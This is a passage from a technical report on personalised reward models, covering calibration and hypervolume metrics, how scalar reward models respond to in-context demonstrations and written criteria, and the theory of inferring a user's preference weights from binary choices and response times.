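The majority-following model scores better if it makes some mistakes. If it misjudges 20% of pairs, its p(r) is 0.2 when r is below one half and 0.8 when r is above it, which is closer to the diagonal on average. Its errors of 0.11 and 0.13 are almost the same as the 0.10 and 0.14 that Hong and colleagues report for ICRM with 32 demonstrations on a safety dataset. The averages alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that matches proportions from one that follows the majority imperfectly. A plot of p(r) can, because the curve rises steadily for the first model and jumps at one half for the second.

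Short lists of demonstrations cause a smaller problem. With four demonstrations, the only possible shares are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If each intended share is rounded to the nearest of these, a model that matches the actual share exactly still has an error of 0.05.

Hong and colleagues call their measure ECE, which normally stands for expected calibration error and compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. Their formula uses only rankings. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are reversed and a model correctly concludes that each original preference has a 70% chance of holding. It gives the originally chosen response the higher score in every pair, so p(0.3) is 0 and the gap is 0.3. A model with perfect probabilities in the usual sense can therefore get the majority-following score of 0.18.

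### Matching proportions or following the majority

Which behaviour is better depends on why the demonstrations disagree. Suppose Nadia makes ten choices and picks the short answer in seven. She may just be inconsistent. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were 68% consistent, as they would be if they followed a steady preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). At that rate, two or three stray choices in ten are normal, so Nadia probably prefers short answers and the model should rank the short one first every time. If it ranked the detailed answer first on a random 30% of pairs, it would agree with her steady preference only 70% of the time.

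If the ten choices came from ten people, the three exceptions would represent users like Tom. Always ranking the short answer first satisfies only the 70% who prefer it. Ranking it first on a random 70% of pairs gives the majority its preference 70% of the time and the minority 30%, so average agreement falls from 70% to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Somebody might accept that loss to avoid always ranking against the minority's preference. For training a language model, though, a 70% probability on each pair would be better than a ranking that favours different groups on different pairs.

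*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when directed to, from distributional pluralism, in which its answers occur in the same proportions as in a target population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. Mixture calibration error is better suited to measuring distributional pluralism, so a low value is weak evidence that a model can work out what one slightly inconsistent person wants.

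Neither strategy handles preferences that depend on the topic. If Nadia's three detailed answers were all about cooking, the model should prefer detail on cooking and brevity elsewhere. Randomly swapped labels contain no such pattern, so the test cannot show whether a model would detect it.

### Hypervolume

Hong and colleagues use two parts of RM-Bench to test objectives that conflict but are not exact opposites. One part contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the better response answers them. The other contains harmful prompts, and the better response refuses. They mix demonstrations from the two parts in five proportions and record two accuracies for each mix, which gives five points on a graph.

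Hypervolume condenses the points into one number. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to compare sets of trade-offs. Each point defines a rectangle with one corner at the point and the opposite corner at a fixed reference point, here zero accuracy on both objectives. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlap once. If a model can reach accuracies of (0.5, 0.9), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.5), the area is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.71. The maximum is 1, which requires perfect accuracy on both objectives at once.

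A model that ignores its demonstrations produces the same point for every mix, so its hypervolume is the product of its two accuracies. That product can be high here because the two parts of RM-Bench contain different prompts, and a model can be accurate on both. Liu and colleagues report that the static scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.1% on the harmless prompts and 98.3% on the harmful ones. Its hypervolume is therefore 0.92 without any steering.

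A model that follows the majority of its demonstrations can score much lower. If it answers everything when most demonstrations favour answering and refuses everything when most favour refusal, its points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose rectangles have no area. If an even mix made it choose at random, that would add the point (0.5, 0.5) and raise the hypervolume to 0.25. On these data, hypervolume mainly measures whether a model can distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

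When the objectives disagree on every test pair, the two accuracies add up to 1, so a model that ignores its demonstrations can score at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model that matches five evenly spaced mixes exactly scores 0.375, and no set of five points can exceed 0.42. A score of 0.4 would therefore be excellent here, though it would be very poor on the RM-Bench prompts.

Hypervolume can also be highly sensitive to the choice of reference point, and points outside the reference region add nothing to it (*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, 2026). Setting the reference point at 50% accuracy on both objectives, the accuracy expected from guessing, would reduce the Skywork model's score from 92% of the maximum to 83%. That would leave more room to measure improvement from steering, but it would ignore any mix that pushed one accuracy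 below 50%.

Hypervolume does not depend on which mix of demonstrations produced which point, so a model that refused more often after seeing demonstrations in favour of answering could score as well as one that adapted correctly. The individual accuracies show the direction of adaptation. ICRM adapted in the right direction, since a larger share of demonstrations in favour of answering raised its accuracy on the harmless prompts and lowered it on the harmful ones.

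## What a scalar model does with demonstrations in its input

When Nadia's or Tom's past choices are placed before the bread question, a scalar model receives a different input for each person, so its scores can differ too. But a ranking depends only on the margin between the scores, and many of the ways extra text can change the scores don't affect that margin.

### Why most changes cancel

Write C for the demonstrations, x for the prompt and y for the response. One way to split the score is

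r(C, x, y) = a(x, y) + b(C, x) + c(C, x, y)

Here a is the score without demonstrations, and b is a shift that the demonstrations cause whichever response follows. The last part, c, is an interaction: a change that depends on the demonstrations and the response together. In the margin between two responses, b appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out:

margin = [a(x, y₁) − a(x, y₂)] + [c(C, x, y₁) − c(C, x, y₂)]

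In the small network used earlier, the head's weights were (0.4, 0.2, 0.6), and the short and detailed bread answers scored 1.2 and 0.4. Suppose that putting Tom's three choices in the input adds (1, 0, −0.5) to both hidden states. Each score rises by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the margin stays at 0.8 and the model still ranks the short answer first, which is the wrong order for Tom.

To correct the ranking, the demonstrations have to change the two hidden states differently, and by enough to reverse the original margin. If they add (0, 0, −1) to the state for the short answer and (0, 0, 1) to the state for the detailed one, the scores become 0.6 and 1.0, and the margin is −0.4. Half that change would leave a margin of 0.2. The model's predicted probability that the short answer is preferred would fall from 69% to 55%, but the model would still rank it first.

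The interaction Tom needs can be modelled as a product. Let s be +1 if the demonstrations favour long answers and −1 if they favour short ones, and let ℓ be +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. If c = k × s × ℓ, the short answer's margin is 0.8 − 2k for Tom and 0.8 + 2k for Nadia, so their rankings differ once k exceeds 0.4. If s and ℓ were added instead, s would cancel because it is the same for both responses, and Tom and Nadia would get the same ranking.

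Computing s is harder. The network has to match each label to the right text, find what the chosen responses have in common, and carry the result forward. It can do this before it reaches the response being scored, but it reads from left to right, so its hidden states up to that point are the same whichever response follows. It can therefore combine s with ℓ only at the response's own tokens.

The inputs in ordinary reward model training contain no demonstrations, so the loss depends on a and not on c. Any useful interaction in the finished model must come from the language model's earlier training or from something similar in ordinary prompts.

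Even the prompt, which is present in every training example, can have a weak effect on the score. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question and keeping only the worked solution generally changed reward scores less than deleting parts of the solution. If removing a text changes the score of each of two responses by at most d, it changes the margin between them by at most 2d, so a text with little effect on either score has little effect on the ranking. This may be an extreme case, though, because worked solutions often make the question obvious.

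### Demonstrations given to finished models

Hong and colleagues tested two released static models by adding the same demonstrations that ICRM received to their inputs, without further training. The first, which they call BTRM, appears to be version 0.2 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, because they name that model when they use BTRM elsewhere in the paper. The second, GRM, is also a scalar model, but its training regularises the hidden states to help it generalise.

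In the paper, the input begins with the demonstrations, each giving a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response under short headings. The test prompt and a single response follow, and the input contains no instructions. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the same part of RM-Bench as the test pair (chat, safety, code or mathematics) and averaged accuracy over four random seeds.

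| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (%) | 70.2 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| GRM (%) | 68.2 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.9 |
| ICRM (%) | not reported | 60.5 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 70.8 |

Demonstrations made both static models slightly worse. The paper gives no spread for their scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but neither model's accuracy rose at any step.

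The demonstrations must have changed some rankings, so the interaction was not zero. If they had only shifted both scores equally, every ranking would have stayed the same and BTRM would have remained at 70.2%. A likely reason for the fall is that the input was unlike anything in training, with up to 64 other people's questions and 128 answers before the response to be scored.

The static models could gain little from the demonstrations in this test, because the demonstrations expressed widely shared preferences that the models had already learned in ordinary training.

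The table also has no results for reversed demonstrations. Hong and colleagues write that their scalar baselines cannot adapt to reversed labels because training has fixed them. That is certain when the input contains no demonstrations, but when it does contain them, only an experiment can show whether the model adapts. They could have run one by swapping the labels in the same 64 demonstrations. If the swap had no effect, BTRM would still agree with the original labels on 67.8% of pairs and with the reversed ones on 32.2%. Agreement with the reversed labels above 32.2% would mean that the model was responding to the demonstrations' labels to some extent.

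### Static models can follow written criteria

There is good evidence that ordinary training allows some interaction between context and response. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave static scalar models a written criterion instead of labelled examples. Each test prompt has two responses and two criteria, and each criterion favours a different response. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for nutritional facts and history, the other for the economic impact on the food industry, and each response meets one of them. A model that ignored the criterion would pick the right response 50% of the time.

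Without a criterion, the two static scalar models, UltraRM and Mistral RM, scored 52.3% and 51.0%. With one, they scored 87.6% and 86.7%, although they had not been trained for this task. When they had to infer what mattered from a described situation, such as a student writing for a nutrition class, they scored 77.3% and 74.9%.

Ordinary preference data may explain why reward models handle criteria and demonstrations differently. Many prompts already include requirements such as "use a formal tone", and annotators tend to prefer responses that meet them, so training teaches the reward model to check a response against a stated requirement. Prompts rarely list someone's earlier choices and leave the model to infer the requirement.

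Written criteria had much less effect when they conflicted with general quality. Pitis and colleagues added a note to two other datasets, saying that the goal was to find bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that fully obeyed the note would reverse all its preferences, so it would agree with the original labels only where it had previously disagreed.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, no note (%) | Chatbot Arena, with note (%) | Preference Bench, no note (%) | Preference Bench, with note (%) |
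|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1 | 71.9 | 88.8 | 46.7 |
| Mistral RM | 77.6 | 64.8 | 89.4 | 50.5 |

If UltraRM had fully followed the reversed demonstrations on the Chatbot Arena data, its accuracy would have fallen from 77.1% to 22.9%. It fell by 5.2 points, about a tenth of that amount. The formula for the margin may explain why. Both pineapple essays are reasonable, so their scores without a criterion are probably close, and a modest interaction can reverse their order. The original margin between a good answer and a bad one is larger, so reversing it takes a larger interaction. Reversing preferences about safety or honesty would be difficult for the same reason, even if the model interpreted the labels perfectly.

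### Training with demonstrations in the input

Including demonstrations during training makes the Bradley-Terry loss depend on c as well as a, so training can strengthen the interaction between them. But it strengthens any interaction that helps predict the training labels, even one that doesn't involve the labels in the demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the flip rate, trained scalar reward models from two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama3.2-1B-Instruct, which have about half a billion and one billion parameters. Each input contained four demonstrations from a simulated user. The datasets were UF-P-2, which has two users, UF-P-4, which has four, and PersonalLLM, in which each user's preferences come from a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models.

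The flip rate was low, averaging 14.05% across the datasets and models. For the Qwen model, it was 6.8% on UF-P-2 and 20.8% on UF-P-4.

To check whether the models were simply ignoring their demonstrations, the researchers compared training accuracy with and without them. The results for UF-P-2 rule that out:

| Base model | Training accuracy without demonstrations (%) | Training accuracy with demonstrations (%) | Test accuracy with demonstrations (%) |
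|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.4 | 97.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 49.6 | 99.8 | 51.9 |

The demonstrations let both models fit the training data almost perfectly, but the models barely generalized to new prompts. The low flip rate helps explain the poor test accuracy, since a model that rarely changes its ranking between two users with opposite preferences cannot do much better than 50%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts. In a long input, a model may fail to connect the words "chosen" and "rejected" with the right responses and instead use something easier to detect, such as which questions the user had asked before.

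The dataset's construction makes this plausible. Every set of four demonstrations came from a shared pool of 100 pairs, which allows about 3.9 million different sets. UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training examples, so almost every example had its own set. A model could therefore memorise which answer went with a particular set of texts, without using the labels. This would work very well in training but be useless for a new prompt. Training would then do little to teach the model a better method, because pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely affect training.

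The experiments show that the models used the demonstrations and that the labels had little influence on test predictions, but they don't identify what the models used instead of the labels. Measuring the flip rate on training pairs would help. Swapping the labels should rarely change those predictions either if the models had memorised only the texts, but it should change many of them if the models had memorised the texts and labels together.

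Shortcuts are a known problem in Bradley-Terry training even without demonstrations. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited chosen responses to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and tone while keeping the content. These edits substantially shifted an ordinary reward model's margins and sometimes reversed its preference. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.3%, worse than guessing. Giving less weight to the training pairs most sensitive to such edits raised this to 50.0%. A developer could try something similar with demonstrations by swapping their labels and giving less weight to training examples where the model's preference should have changed but didn't.

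### Telling the model to read the labels

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler fix, which was to explain the task in a paragraph placed before the demonstrations during both training and testing. They told the model to pay attention to the labels in every example, explained that the labels and not the order of the responses showed the user's preference, and asked it to reward responses that resembled the chosen ones. They tried this only with the Qwen model.

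| Dataset | Measure | Without instruction (%) | With instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Flip rate | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| UF-P-2 | Test accuracy | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| UF-P-4 | Flip rate | 20.8 | 8.2 |
| UF-P-4 | Test accuracy | 60.5 | 58.8 |

The instruction helped slightly on UF-P-2 but hurt on the other dataset, where the flip rate fell by more than half. The gain on UF-P-2 is too small to mean much, because accuracy without the instruction had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across three random seeds.

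The failure makes sense if training caused the problem. The same paragraph appeared in every input, so it gave the model no information about which response to prefer. It could only help by changing how the model processed the demonstrations, and the loss would not have driven that change if a shortcut already fitted the training labels. A language model with half a billion parameters is also poor at following complicated instructions, so a larger one might have responded better to the paragraph.

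### How far the diagnosis extends

Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be intrinsic to learning preferences from examples in the input. Their evidence is too narrow for such a general conclusion, because both models were very small and all the users were simulated.

Four demonstrations contained enough information to distinguish a user who values honesty from one who values helpfulness. Fast weights, the paper's remedy, reached 75.4% on UF-P-2 with the same Qwen model and the same number of demonstrations. Model size does not seem to fully explain the failure either. Hong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scalar model on inputs with up to 16 demonstrations, as a comparison for ICRM. With 32 demonstrations, its mixture calibration error was 0.26, close to the 0.27 that a model can achieve while ignoring the demonstrations.

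The shortcut could be either more or less harmful with real users. The researchers chose the demonstration questions in these datasets at random, so the questions contained no information about the user, but real users choose their own. Someone who asks how to reset a router between meetings may well prefer a short answer, and a model that had learned this pattern would sometimes be right even if it ignored the labels. It would still fail for Nadia and Tom, who compared the same answers to the same three questions.

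### Training with written criteria

Scalar models do much better when their training inputs contain a written criterion. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples, many of them from the training portion of their own dataset. Accuracy on new prompts rose from 86.7% to 98.5% with criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% with situations. Human annotators agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels, respectively, in a sample of 100. With the note calling for bad answers, the fine-tuned model agreed with the original Preference Bench labels 29.3% of the time, down from 50.5% before fine-tuning. On the Chatbot Arena data it still agreed with 51.8% of the original labels, so it often did not follow the note.

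The structure of the training data probably helped. Each prompt and pair of responses appears with two contexts that require opposite rankings, so the responses alone cannot predict the label. A dataset of demonstrations could do the same by including every record twice, once with the original labels and once with all the labels swapped and the correct answer reversed. Both versions would contain the same texts, so the model could determine which response to prefer only from the labels. This would suit opposed preferences such as Nadia's and Tom's better than tastes that have no clear opposite.

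*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied written criteria on a larger scale, to text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Its scalar model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss and takes the criterion in its system message. The training data contain 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a criterion. For the pairs with a criterion, GPT-4o wrote one that favoured one of two existing responses, and three other models checked that the preference label matched it.

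The researchers tested the model on 3,725 new comparisons, for which three doctoral students wrote the criteria and chose the better response. Its average accuracy over nine tasks was 73.68% without ties and 65.36% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a generative judge and the best of the other models in the study, reached 76.66% and 66.54%, though it could handle only seven of the nine tasks. The scalar model's accuracy with ties is somewhat inflated, because a scalar model needs a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie, and the researchers used the one that gave the highest accuracy on the test.

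Training on the ordinary pairs alone produced lower scores, 65.90% without ties and 58.67% with them. The overall difference of about 7.8 points without ties hides large variation:

| Task | Ordinary pairs only (%) | With criterion pairs added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in text | 62.3 | 85.8 |
| Answering questions about audio | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Answering questions about images | 61.4 | 72.8 |
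| Generating video | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| Generating audio | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| Generating images | 68.0 | 67.1 |

The gain was largest for text answers, at 23.5 points, while image generation lost about a point. Some of the improvement may come from the 69,000 extra training pairs, since the researchers did not replace them with ordinary pairs in the comparison.

These scores do not measure steerability directly, because a criterion often favours the response that most people would prefer anyway, and a model can get such cases right without reading the criterion. Jin and colleagues separated the cases in which the criterion contradicted a model's own preference, but only for generative judges. In those cases, accuracy was 26.3 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the two agreed. The scalar model may have a similar weakness.

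### Descriptions against examples

Jin and colleagues did not test their model with labelled examples, so their results do not show whether a description steers it better than examples would. Comparing their 73.68% with the 53.3% for demonstrations on UF-P-2 would be misleading, because the models differ greatly in size and because each of their criteria names the quality to judge in that particular pair, whereas the demonstrations give only indirect evidence of a user's general taste.

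A result from Pitis and colleagues helps to separate the two difficulties. Let Δ be the user's true margin between two responses. Let Δ̂(c) be the model's margin when it reads the correct description c, and Δ̂(ĉ) its margin when it reads a description ĉ that somebody has inferred. Then

|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error that remains even with the correct description. The second is the additional error from inferring the wrong description. Suppose Nadia's true margin in favour of the short bread answer is 2, and the model gives 1.5 when it reads "prefers short answers". If a system instead infers from her three choices that she dislikes bulleted lists, and the model's margin falls to 0.2, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 1.3. Supplying an accurate description removes the second term. A scalar model that reads raw demonstrations has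 to infer the preference and score the response in a single pass that produces one number.

Pitis and colleagues tested the two steps separately. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a new profile from some of those labelled pairs, and the team's fine-tuned scalar model used it to rank other pairs. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two labelled pairs, 69.6% from eight, 76.2% from 32, and 80.3% with the original profile. Labelled examples can therefore steer a scalar model quite well if a stronger model first turns them into a profile. The test was probably easier than it would be with real people, because GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and interpreted them.

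The advantage of text seems to depend on who writes it. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes PLUS, a method that learns to write a summary of each user for the reward model. When Wang and colleagues tested PLUS with their two small models, raw demonstrations did slightly better than summaries on all three datasets. On UF-P-2 with the Qwen model, demonstrations scored 53.3% and summaries 51.8%. Both scores are so close to guessing that their order matters little, but they give no sign that summarising four choices is enough to make a small scalar model perform well. An accurate description is the better input for the scalar models tested so far, but for a new user like Nadia, someone still has to infer that description from her choices.

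## What a new user's choices can reveal in theory

The small scalar models in the previous section made little use of the labels in their demonstrations. One possible explanation is that the labels contain too little information, but in theory a model can learn a new user's preferences from binary labels if there are enough of them. Sun and colleagues make the strongest claim to the contrary, that adapting to an unseen user from binary labels is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". They propose adding response times, which record how long the user took over each choice. Their mathematics supports only the narrower conclusion that one simple kind of network cannot predict every user's preferences correctly.

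### A linear model of one user

Sun and colleagues describe each response by a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), that is the same for all users. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(x, y)ᵀθ, where θ is the user's own list of weights. In a reward model, φ could be the last hidden state and θ a personal scalar head. User-vector methods estimate something like θ in practice. The theoretical question is whether a network can infer θ from demonstrations alone.

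For each demonstration, the network receives the difference between the two responses' features, δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀), and a label z, which is +1 if the user chose y₁ and −1 if they chose y₀. The user's true margin is δᵀθ, and the Bradley-Terry model gives P(z = +1) = σ(δᵀθ). Suppose the only feature is brevity, and the two responses always differ by one unit. Then δ is +1 when y₁ is shorter and −1 when it is longer. Nadia's θ is positive and Tom's is negative.

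The network is a transformer, the standard design for language models, cut down to a single attention layer. An attention layer combines information from different positions in the input according to how well they match. This one also lacks softmax, the step that normally turns the matches into shares adding up to 1. For a new pair with feature difference δ_new and M demonstrations, its prediction is

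predicted margin = [(1/M) Σ zᵢδᵢ]ᵀ U δ_new

The network multiplies each label by its feature difference, averages the results, and applies a matrix U that turns the average into an estimate of the user's weights. Training on many users determines U, which then stays fixed for every new user.

The first theorem rules out poor training as the cause of any remaining error. If the features are bounded and the training users vary enough, exactly one U minimizes the training loss. With N demonstrations per training user, the gap between that U and the best U for unlimited data shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

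### Why the prediction stays biased

As the number of demonstrations grows, the average settles at its expected value. The expected label for a pair is P(z = +1) − P(z = −1), which equals tanh(δᵀθ/2). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The average therefore approaches

μ(θ) = E[tanh(δᵀθ/2) δ]

To predict every user's probabilities correctly, the decoder would have to recover each user's θ from μ(θ). But μ(θ) is nonlinear in θ and U is a fixed linear map, so U can be exact for some users but not for all.

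In the brevity example, μ(θ) is tanh(θ/2) and U is a single number. A user with θ = 1 has an average of 0.46, so a decoder that is exact for this user multiplies by 1/0.462 = 2.16. Applying it to other users gives these results:

| True θ | Average of label × feature | Decoded θ | True probability of choosing the short answer (%) | Predicted probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 62 | 63 |
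| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 73 | 73 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.96 | 95 | 88 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 99.8 | 90 |

The average cannot exceed 1, so the decoded θ cannot exceed 2.16. The predicted probability therefore stays at or below 90%, even if the user always picks short answers.

Sun and colleagues use the same feature differences to prove their second theorem, the impossibility result. Their population contains users whose chances of choosing y₁ when δ is +1 are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They show that the best U for this population is below 6, while a user with θ above 6 would need a larger one. The proof contains a stray factor of one half, but the conclusion still holds without it. The corrected U is about 2.6, which is exact only for users with θ at 0 or near ±1.95.

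The theorem concerns probabilities, so a wrong probability counts as a failure even when the ranking is right. In the table, the network predicts 88% for the user with θ = 3, but the true probability is 95%. The decoded θ always has the same sign as the true one in this example, so the network ranks the short answer first for everyone like Nadia and last for everyone like Tom.

### The labels do identify the user

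The following argument is this report's own analysis. Take two users with different weights, θ and θ′, and let a = δᵀθ and b = δᵀθ′ be their margins on the same pair. Then

[μ(θ) − μ(θ′)]ᵀ(θ − θ′) = E[(tanh(a/2) − tanh(b/2)) (a − b)]

Because tanh is strictly increasing, the two brackets on the right have the same sign whenever a and b differ, so their product is positive. If the feature differences span the whole space, any change in a user's weights alters the margin on some pairs. The expectation is then positive, so users with different weights θ and θ′ have different averages μ(θ) and μ(θ′). An unlimited record of binary choices therefore determines θ exactly.

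The same fact follows from a standard convexity argument. The function μ is the gradient of E[2 ln cosh(δᵀθ/2)], which is strictly convex when the feature differences span the space. The gradient of a strictly convex function never takes the same value at two points.

This conflicts with the paper's explanation of its theorem. Sun and colleagues write that binary labels record only the sign of the margin, and that the averages lie on a curved, typically low-dimensional surface where different users can become indistinguishable. The point about signs would be right if users always chose the answer they preferred. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, note that labels without any randomness lose all information about the size of the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, users sometimes choose the answer they like less, and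 they do so less often when their preference is stronger. A user who picks the short answer 73% of the time has θ = 1, and one who picks it 95% of the time has θ = 3. The correct decoder in the brevity example takes the log-odds of that share, a curved function that no fixed multiplication can reproduce.

Ordinary statistical methods can recover θ. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights in a linear Bradley-Terry model. With d features and n comparisons, the error bound shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it.

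All the choices must come from people with the same weights. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which each label may come from a different anonymous person. In that setting, choices alone cannot determine the population's average preference. This is the pooling problem described earlier for static scalar models, and it does not arise when all the demonstrations come from Nadia.

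The pairs also have to differ in every feature that matters. If the two options in each of Nadia's three pairs have the same tone, her choices give no information about her taste in tone. Response times would not help, because the theorem that supports using them requires the same condition.

Three choices reveal much less about θ than an unlimited record would. A user with θ = 3 would pick the short answer all three times with probability 86%, and a user with θ = 1 would do so with probability 39%, so Nadia's record favours the stronger preference by only about two to one. Because all her labels agree, maximum likelihood would give her an infinite θ, so the linear decoder's 2.16 is a more sensible guess. For a new user with only a few demonstrations, the shortage of data can easily matter more than the bias in the theorem.

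### When a fixed decoder ranks correctly

The brevity example has one feature, so the decoder could get the strength of a preference wrong but not its direction. With several features, it can also get their relative importance wrong, and then some rankings will be wrong. Whether this happens depends on the features and on the training users. This analysis is again this report's own, but it uses a known result, Stein's lemma.

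Suppose the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma converts the average of a function times a normal variable into the average of the function's slope. Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu (2017), in *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models*, apply it to models of this type with uncorrelated features. For a general Σ and Bradley-Terry choices, it gives

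μ(θ) = c(θ) Σθ

where c(θ) is half the average of 1 − tanh²(δᵀθ/2), which is always positive. A decoder proportional to the inverse covariance, U = kΣ⁻¹ with k positive, turns this into k c(θ) θ. That is the user's true list of weights multiplied by a positive number. Every margin changes by the same factor, so every ranking is right and only the strength is wrong.

The error in predicted preference strength can still be large. Suppose the decoder is exact for users whose margins have a standard deviation of 1. For a user whose margins have a standard deviation of 3, it shrinks every margin to 56% of its true size. If this user's true preference probability on a pair is 95%, the decoder predicts 84%.

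The result does not depend on the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. Plan and Vershynin prove that, with normally distributed features, averaging the product of label and features recovers the direction of the weights even when the link between margins and choice probabilities is unknown. According to *Structured signal recovery from non-linear and heavy-tailed measurements* (2016), the underlying result for normal features dates from 1983, and later work extended it to all elliptically symmetric distributions.

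Training does not always produce a decoder of this form. Suppose brevity and plain tone are independent normal features with variance 1. Half the training users care only about brevity, with a weight of 3 or −3, and the other half only about tone, with a weight of 1 or −1. The best decoder recovers all of these users' weights exactly by multiplying the average for brevity by 4.35 and the average for tone by 2.42. But for a new user who weights both features equally, it gives brevity 1.8 times as much weight as tone. The network then misranks about 9% of this user's pairs, even with unlimited demonstrations.

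Features far from a normal distribution can have the same effect. Suppose each demonstration varies either brevity or tone by one unit, and a user gives brevity a weight of 3 and plainness of tone a weight of 1. The decoder that recovers a weight of 1 exactly estimates these weights as 1.96 and 1. If the first answer in a new pair is one unit briefer and the second is 2.5 units plainer, the user prefers the first by a margin of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The predicted margin is 1.96 − 2.5 = −0.54, so the decoder ranks the second answer first.

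The one-layer network can therefore fail at ranking too, so the limitation is more serious than the brevity example suggests. It comes from the decoder, though, and larger transformers can do better. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate logistic regression on the examples in its input if the fitting problem is well behaved. Logistic regression on feature differences is the maximum-likelihood method for linear Bradley-Terry rewards, so such a network would recover the strength of a user's preferences as well as their direction.

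That proof shows only that suitable network weights exist. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, show how training could find them in a related case. They train one softmax attention layer to imitate a single step of gradient descent, then apply it repeatedly, with each pass improving the estimate of θ. Their guarantee covers tasks unlike those in training. Because labels are deterministic in their setting, the network recovers only the direction of θ, which is enough for ranking.

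### Response times as a measure of strength

Sun and colleagues solve the problem by changing the data instead of the network. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equal. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of such decisions in psychology, describes a person gathering noisy evidence until it clearly favours one side:

evidence at time τ = vτ + B(τ)

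Here v is the user's true margin, δᵀθ, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The user chooses y₁ if the evidence reaches +½ first, and y₀ if it reaches −½ first. With a larger margin, the evidence reaches the correct boundary sooner and more reliably. Ignoring response times, the model's choice probabilities are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The average label and the average decision time t are

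E[z] = tanh(v/2)

E[t] = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

Dividing the first by the second removes the curved function:

v = ½ × E[z] / E[t]

In the brevity example, when y₁ is the shorter answer, the user with θ = 1 has an average label of 0.462 and an average time of 0.231 in the model's units. Dividing the average label by the average time and halving the result gives 1, which is the user's θ. The user with θ = 3 has averages of 0.905 and 0.151, and the same calculation gives 3. The second user's choices are more consistent and take about two thirds as long.

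The network can then use z/t in place of z. Sun and colleagues assume that K people share the same θ and answer every question. For each question, they divide the average label by the average time. As K and the number of demonstrations grow, the average of (z/t)δ approaches 2Σθ. This is linear in θ, so the single decoder U = Σ⁻¹ works for every user, including types absent from training. The bound on the squared error for a new user has terms in 1/M, 1/N, 1/K and 1/√(NK).

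The term in 1/K is a problem for a reward model that adapts to Nadia alone, because K is then 1. If many people with the same θ answered each question, the term would be small and response times would be unnecessary in principle. The share choosing y₁ would approach σ(v), so its log-odds would approach v. Response times would still help when all K people agree, because the log-odds are then infinite.

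With a single person, dividing each label by its own response time gives an estimate that is too high on average, because very fast choices produce very large ratios. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average of z/t is 79% too high for a margin of 1 and 56% too high for a margin of 3. In the brevity example, a decoder set correctly for θ = 1 would estimate θ = 3 as 2.63, which is closer than the 1.96 from labels alone but still too low.

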